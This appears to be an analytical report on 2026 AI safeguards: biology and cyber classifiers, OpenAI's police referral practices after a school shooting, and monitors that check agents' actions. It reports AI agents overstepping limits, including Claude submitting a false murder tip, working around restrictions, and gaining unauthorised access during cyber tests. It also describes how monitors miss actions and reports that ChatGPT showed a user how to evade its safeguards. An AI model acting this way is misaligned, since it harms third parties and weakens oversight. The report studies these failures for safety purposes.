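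People who look for new techniques provide better evidence about unknown ones. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test period. A developer can also keep one family of attacks out of the training data and test on that family alone, though this still only covers attacks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI did this with one of the attackers it used to test GPT-6 Astra.

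As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no number for this, so outsiders could not work out how many programmers it affected, or how much.

### Fewer fallbacks from August

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, help students and give doctors and nurses more support. It still didn't handle requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, which went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback used at launch. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the company was still barring dual-use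 work.

Anthropic calls the change a reduction in false positives, but a false positive here can be either a request the classifier flagged by mistake or a harmless request its rules required it to flag. Since Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, many of the early fallbacks must have been harmless requests flagged correctly under the rules. The August update changed both the rules and the classifier, so the 85% partly reflects a change of policy, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects.

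The remaining disagreement is harder to remove through training. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to analyse such a toxin may not show who is asking, as with the cyber requests that Google and OpenAI screen, so Anthropic also relies on verification. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

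Anthropic also reduced cybersecurity interventions in September, with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer of them per session. It also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August reduction counted again, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

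By September, Anthropic also let any Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking riskier cyber work. In June, a report that Fable had identified vulnerabilities had helped take the model off the market for nearly three weeks. Allowing these searches fits Anthropic's claim that the Amazon bypass had reached only low-risk behaviour, though Anthropic sells the function and so isn't a neutral judge of its risk. Fable 5.1's classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic had widened the safety margin again to allow for the new model's greater cyber skills.

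The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic recently expanded.

The tests in the 5.2 system card show why the biology restrictions remain. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without the model. The same estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its higher biological-risk threshold, but wants the company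 to say what result would cross that threshold.

### Launching early or waiting

Anthropic argues that without the broad classifiers, it would have had to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it built better ones. For biologists, this is a fairly good argument, because they would not have had Fable during the delay either, and with fallback they at least kept Opus. Everyone else got the new model sooner. As promised, Anthropic also narrowed the biology classifier within two months.

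The argument is weaker for programmers. Anthropic added the July classifier in response to a bypass it considered minor, and the classifier made Fable less useful for routine coding than it had been at launch. Customers could also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

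Customers complain about fallbacks, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to reduce them and publish the reduction, but nobody complains when a classifier misses a dangerous request. In August, Anthropic said it had verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction came with more missed dangerous requests.

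## After the flag: violent threats and reports to the police

Blocking a reply does little to stop a user who plans to shoot people and needs little more from the chatbot. Someone has to read the conversation and decide whether to warn the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to warn them about a 17-year-old in the Canadian province of British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

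### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

She had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but only banned the account. A spokesperson later said her activity did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious ...", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

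The automated system therefore flagged the right person eight months early. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI saw an imminent risk. Its vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). But The Next Web (2026) reports that some of the employees who read the conversations did see an imminent risk and recommended contacting the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

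Victims and their families have since sued, alleging that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. His quoted reply doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

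The remedy depends on which account is right. If the reviewers misjudged the conversations, OpenAI needs better criteria or training. If executives overruled them, better criteria would help only if OpenAI also changed who makes the final decision.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. A ban stops the conversations that worried the reviewers, but the company then loses track of the user unless it recognises their next account.

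Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. US prosecutors allege that she discussed her preparations with a man in Washington state between November 2025 and February 2026, which means much of the planning they describe came after the flag. But police had already answered mental health calls about her, and had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their owner. Officers who knew this might have taken the conversations more seriously than reviewers who saw only the chats.

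### What Canada and OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that federal ministers met company representatives in Ottawa on 24 February and later called the meeting "disappointing". Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct point of contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. She also wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police under its newer criteria.

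Fortune (2026) reports that in April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in the local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. The families of seven victims sued that month, and thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, asking for damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal to allege that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. The suit therefore doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

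Outsiders still can't examine the evidence properly. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist then published some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The province's privacy commissioner, who is conducting a separate investigation, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October OpenAI asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

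### The standard at each step

OpenAI described its current process in April 2026. O'Leary's letter describes part of its earlier process, and Gizmodo reported in 2025 that a human reviewer could refer a user to the police if the user posed an imminent threat to others.

| Step | In June 2025 | Since the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Signs of possible violent activity; threshold not public | Similar signs, with more attention to patterns across long conversations; threshold still not public |
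| Human review | Did the user break the usage policy, and does the account warrant a referral? | Trained reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation and past behaviour, then dismiss, ban or escalate |
| Ban | A serious breach of the usage policy | The same, with a promise of better detection of the user's other accounts |
| In-depth investigation | Unclear | Signs of potentially serious real-world harm; investigators apply structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
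| Referral to the police | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing |

Both the old and new standards use the words "imminent" and "credible", so the main change is how much evidence OpenAI requires. If a user writes for days about shooting people at a school but doesn't name a school, date or gun, a reviewer applying the old standard could easily conclude that there was no plan to report, but the same conversations could go to the police under the new one. The new standard is also harder to apply consistently, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies it because the company hasn't published its structured criteria.

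A reviewer deciding on a ban can usually tell from the text whether somebody has broken a rule. Deciding on a referral to the police means judging whether that person will hurt anyone, which depends on facts outside the text, such as access to a gun.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which would be before the shooting. The change could have helped in this case only if OpenAI had also reviewed its earlier bans, and she doesn't mention it doing so. When a company loosens its standard for reporting users to the police, those it has already banned remain unreported unless someone reopens their cases.

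In October 2026 OpenAI announced some milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so such an alert might have reached a parent, but only if their accounts had been linked.

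OpenAI can reasonably end a chat on weaker evidence than it would need to report someone to the police. But it hasn't defined the warning signs it looks for, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out.

### What 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not publish the number of flags, human reviews or bans.

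Without those numbers, the figure is almost no help in judging how well the process works. Two companies might each refer 200 users in a quarter, one after reviewing 400 flagged accounts and the other after reviewing 40,000. The first may be reporting people too readily, or its classifiers may flag only the most alarming cases. The second may be ignoring real threats, or its classifiers may be flagging a lot of crime fiction. A rise to 300 referrals the next quarter could come from more threats, more users, a better classifier or a looser standard.

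The number of flags and reviews would show how selective OpenAI is in reporting users to the police. To judge whether it reports the right people, outsiders would also need to know what the police found and what happened to the users it didn't report, who are the hardest to follow. Until February 2026, the Tumbler Ridge account would have looked like a success in OpenAI's statistics, because the system had detected a violent user and the company had banned her.

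Even an arrest doesn't show whether a referral was right. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its statement that referrals help to disrupt violent plots. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to the report Rijo cites, OpenAI gave information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so his case is probably not among the 200.

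The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is a serious flaw, for much the same reason that Anthropic's classifier reads both sides of an exchange.

OpenAI publishes only a total for the reports it makes on its own initiative, but for requests from the authorities it already publishes how often it disclosed data. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

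OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including referrals by country, bans or the number of chats it ended.

### Reporting sooner, and who else gets reported

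The best argument for reporting sooner is that the police know things the company doesn't. OpenAI's reviewers have to judge whether a threat is credible from the conversations alone, while the police can check whether the person has guns, a history of violence or a recent crisis, and can visit them. On this view, the company should decide only whether a threat is serious enough to be worth checking, and let the police judge whether it is credible.

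Some critics also distrust the company's motives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people who examine these safety systems are the same people who profit from them. He criticises letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would also have taken the June 2025 decision away from OpenAI's leaders, whatever their reasons.

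The argument against a lower standard is that it would send the police conversations from people who pose no threat. People write violent fiction, make dark jokes, vent about an ex-partner, or ask for help because their own thoughts frighten them. Real attackers are so rare that most flags are wrong even with a good classifier, and human reviewers catch only some of these errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of OpenAI's 200 referrals concern people who would have attacked somebody, and that a looser standard would produce 1,000 referrals, including 40 such people. The police would hear about 20 more future attackers and 780 more people who would never have attacked anyone. Many people would accept that if each of the 780 got a short, polite visit. It looks much worse if some of them spend weeks in detention, or live in a country where the police also look for political dissent.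 People who are afraid of being reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece, acknowledges the danger of mass surveillance but answers that a ban following human review is already a well-filtered signal. It proposes escalating only accounts that show repeated fixation on violence, planning language or practical preparation. This is a good answer to the fear that every alarming word would reach the police. Whether it is practical depends on how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence, which the company hasn't published. The police could probably check a few hundred such reports a quarter, but tens of thousands would bury the serious ones.

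A company could also tell the police who the person is and summarise the threat, then hand over the full chat only if the police establish grounds for it. That would expose less of an innocent person's private life, but the police would still know the person's name, and a summary can mislead as easily as a one-sided transcript.

If a mandatory reporting law punished companies for missed threats but not for needless reports, they would protect themselves by reporting more, including cases their own reviewers thought harmless. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already push OpenAI in that direction, because the families of people killed by a user the company hadn't reported have a strong reason to sue, while someone whose chats were needlessly sent to the police may never find out.

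## Checking an AI agent's actions before they run

An AI agent runs commands, sends messages and buys things, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads what it wrote. A monitoring classifier for agents therefore has to assess each action before it runs, but an action's wording often doesn't show whether it is harmful. For example, a command that deletes three old branches (separate lines of work in a shared code project) is routine if the user owns them and wants them gone, but destructive if one holds a colleague's unfinished work. To distinguish these cases, the classifier has to compare the command with what the user authorised.

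The user is usually the person at risk from an agent's actions, rather than someone suspected of misuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and, to finish the task, go further than the user wanted. It may misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this happen. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for the first two.

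### The check on OpenAI's dots

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which are always-on agents inside ChatGPT. They run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. A dot keeps working between conversations, so the user often isn't watching when it is about to act.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls on what a dot does: Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before the dot acts. A freelance designer who wants her dot to chase unpaid invoices might meet them like this:

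1. She connects her email and accounting apps and chooses what the dot may do alone. She adds a rule that it must ask before writing to a client.
2. While she is away, the dot looks through the apps for overdue invoices. The research that dots do unprompted is read-only, as Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports, so at this point it can find an overdue invoice but can't send anything.
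3. She tells the dot to deal with the invoices, and it drafts a reminder. Before the reminder goes out, the separate check has to establish whether sending it fits her request and her rules.
4. Her rule requires her approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that ChatGPT can show before an app acts, naming the app and the proposed action. The options can include refusing, allowing the action once, allowing low-risk actions from then on and, for some personal accounts, ending the prompts altogether.

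Without her written rule, the check would have to infer whether "deal with the invoices" includes emailing clients. It still has to infer what she wants in situations she didn't think of in advance.

Auto-review is a similar check in OpenAI's Codex. The coding agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, the request goes to a second agent instead of a person. The second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, then decides whether to approve the request and gives a reason. OpenAI argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The check on dots may work differently, but any agent that approved its own actions would face the same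 pressure.

Some actions still need the user's approval, but approvals differ in how much they cover. For each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Approving a saved login covers much more, because the dot then stays signed in to the website until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, 2026, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*). During that time, only the automated check and the user's rules limit what the dot can do with the account. OpenAI also acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk without removing it.

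### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. Users can also approve specific commands in advance, though auto mode suspends very broad permissions such as "run any shell command". The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

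The classifier is a Claude model with a long set of written instructions, and it receives only the user's messages and the exact actions the agent wants to take. Software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming that a target is safe to delete. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tried leaving both in, and the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When the company removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

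The agent still has to read those web pages and files. A probe scans them first and adds a warning for the agent if it finds something that looks like an attack.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, switching off logging, searching for passwords and sending data to outside services. By default, it treats only the code project in use as trusted. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

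The same model checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no immediately and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons in writing in the second stage before deciding.

### Deleting somebody else's branch

One example in Anthropic's account comes from its log of internal incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. With a few invented details, auto mode would handle the request like this:

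1. The agent lists the branches. This changes nothing, so it should pass.
2. It selects every branch that nobody has touched for three months. One belongs to a colleague on leave. The agent then writes a command to delete them all from the server.
3. The first stage flags the command.
4. The second stage compares it with the request. The user didn't say which branches, or whether to delete them from the server or only from their own computer, and the deletion may be impossible to undo. The classifier blocks it.
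5. The agent receives the refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. It could delete only the user's local copies, or ask.

The classifier's input doesn't include the list from step 1, so it can't detect that one branch belongs to a colleague. It still correctly blocks the command because the user hasn't clearly permitted it. If the user now names two branches and confirms that they should be deleted from the server, the classifier can allow the command based on that message.

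If the user approved deleting a single branch from the server earlier in the session, the classifier may take that approval as covering the whole batch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something that only looked like consent. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down.

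### Published error rates

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

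The second stage therefore clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an interruption every dozen actions would have brought back the problem auto mode was meant to solve. A false positive usually causes little disruption, since the agent tries another approach after the refusal.

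The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were ones that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Results are much worse when requests are deliberately vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the actions it allowed had skipped the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds of action the classifier checks. Because the test was built around ambiguity, 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work, but it does suggest that the wording of a request matters a great deal.

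Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. This is weak evidence, because false alarms alone could account for all of those refusals. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

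The best argument for auto mode is that people stop reading the prompts that ask them to approve commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are safe, that rate alone proves little, so Anthropic had a research company run an experiment. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

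Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. But the testers had none of their own work at risk, and might have been more careful if they had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether code is about to go to a public or a private place and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a test set that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. The change partly reverses the decision to show the classifier so little, though facts about the project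 are harder for an agent to distort than its own account of them.

In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is weak evidence of how well it works. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference in Codex, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

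### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of Claude models doing things on real websites that they should not have done. The cases came from the company's own evaluations and internal use, not from customer traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents misbehave.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

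The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them the following week. The police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

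Claude had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions doesn't block harmful actions that its author left out. Claude Code's stricter rule, which treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised, might have stopped the false tip, but this is uncertain because the test told Claude to choose its own tasks.

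Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a problem for any check that refuses an action and lets the agent continue, so the limits of three and twenty refusals matter.

Two earlier sets of incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests that UK AISI ran with internet access on purpose. It reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and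 affected real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models.

Finding such cases afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four break-ins because it left out some tests that had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. It found no other cases as severe.

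*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added to its evaluations. It checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it does damage, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip involved no escape attempt, and Claude was supposed to be on the web, so this classifier would probably not have caught it.

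After the October review, Anthropic began changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Customers can't easily cut off internet access for an agent whose job is to use the web.

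## Why Anthropic began keeping 30 days of business traffic

Anthropic could search 481 million records for misbehaving agents because it had kept them. It had no such records for some business customers, who had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026 the company stopped accepting ZDR for its most capable models.

### Who had zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), real-time classifiers can still read the text and block a reply, but the provider stores no prompts or replies to check later. ZDR was available to Anthropic customers that call Claude from their own software, whose programmers use Claude Code on an enterprise plan, or that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It was not available to private users or to companies whose staff use the ordinary Claude chat app, so Anthropic already stored their conversations. OpenAI offers ZDR to approved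 businesses that build its models into their own software, and describes its customers' data as including financial records, health data, confidential business plans and unpublished research.

A promise that nobody will misuse their data is not enough for these customers, because attackers can steal whatever a provider stores and courts can demand it. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with a ZDR agreement, because it had no chats of theirs to preserve.

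### The rule of 9 June

The new rule took effect on the day Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) states that the company retains prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, points out that the rule overrides existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements and has no opt-out. Customers could keep ZDR only by staying on other models, such as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

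Companies can make different choices for different work. On Anthropic's own platform, an administrator can turn on retention for one workspace, a separately managed part of the account, while the others keep ZDR. A bank could let its programmers use Fable in one workspace and process loan applications with Opus in another, but it would have to make sure nobody pasted a loan application into the Fable workspace.

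Who stores the data depends on how the customer reaches Claude:

| Route to the model | Who holds the retained data | What a ZDR customer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | Turn on retention in Bedrock |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google's cloud | Turn on retention in Google Cloud |
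| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's page doesn't say | Use a separate Azure subscription |

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Anthropic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some misuse is visible only across many requests.
2. Comparing requests requires keeping them.
3. Therefore the provider must keep them.

OpenAI disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion that it needs to keep this traffic, but accepts that requests that look harmless separately can be part of an attack. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a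 break-in.

Some invented numbers show how weak signals add up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of these questions is five times as likely to come from an attacker as from an administrator. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, then after n of them

odds of an attacker = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 5ⁿ

One question raises the chance to about 1 in 20,000, which is far too low to act on. Eight questions raise it to about 80%. A classifier that judges each question separately would score each one at about 1 in 20,000 and pass all eight.

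But the questions aren't independent. An administrator who asks about a software flaw is likely to ask about remote access next, because both are part of the job. The true chance after eight questions is therefore lower than 80%, and a monitor that treated the questions as independent would wrongly flag many honest security teams.

Anthropic's second reason fits ZDR customers better. A bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but criminals may steal its account or API key (the password its software uses to reach Claude). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, calls this the more grounded case. Anthropic says it has seen stolen accounts and keys used to attack the customers they belonged to, and that it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together. The commentary compares this with the usual reason for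 keeping security logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A 30-day window would cover a theft of that length, and keeping earlier traffic makes it easier to notice a sudden change in how a customer uses Claude. However, the case doesn't show that longer retention would have exposed the thieves sooner, and an attack spread over several months would extend beyond the window.

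The same report weakens the case for applying the rule only to the newest models. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one attempt to copy a model, every case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which customers can still use with ZDR. Anthropic credits Fable's and Mythos's safeguards for the lack of malicious cyber activity on them. But Fable had been available for only about two of those nine months, and monitoring can miss malicious activity. Anthropic singles out these models because of how much more harm they could do, a reason that doesn't depend on past cases.

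### Does comparing requests require keeping them?

Some attack patterns can be detected with very little stored data. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Many of those attempts would probably trigger the real-time classifier, so a running count of flags for each account would be enough to detect the attack without any stored text.

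A high request rate can also be a sign of misuse. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. A counter could detect that rate too, but a company's ordinary software may send requests just as fast.

Counts don't help when every request in a campaign scores below the threshold, as in Houze's example. A provider could store a summary of each request instead of the full text, but a summary of a confidential merger plan is also confidential. Summaries would also be of limited use once somebody discovered a new jailbreak, because investigators would want to search the original wording for earlier uses of it. Forrester lists catching new jailbreaks and reducing false positives among Anthropic's purposes, and both are much easier with the full text. The second premise is therefore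 right about the campaigns that worry Anthropic most, but it doesn't justify keeping everything for every purpose.

### Does the provider have to hold the data?

The premises show that somebody must keep the text where monitoring software can read it, but that could be the customer or a cloud company, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Under Anthropic's own rule in June, data from Bedrock and Google Cloud already stayed with those providers.

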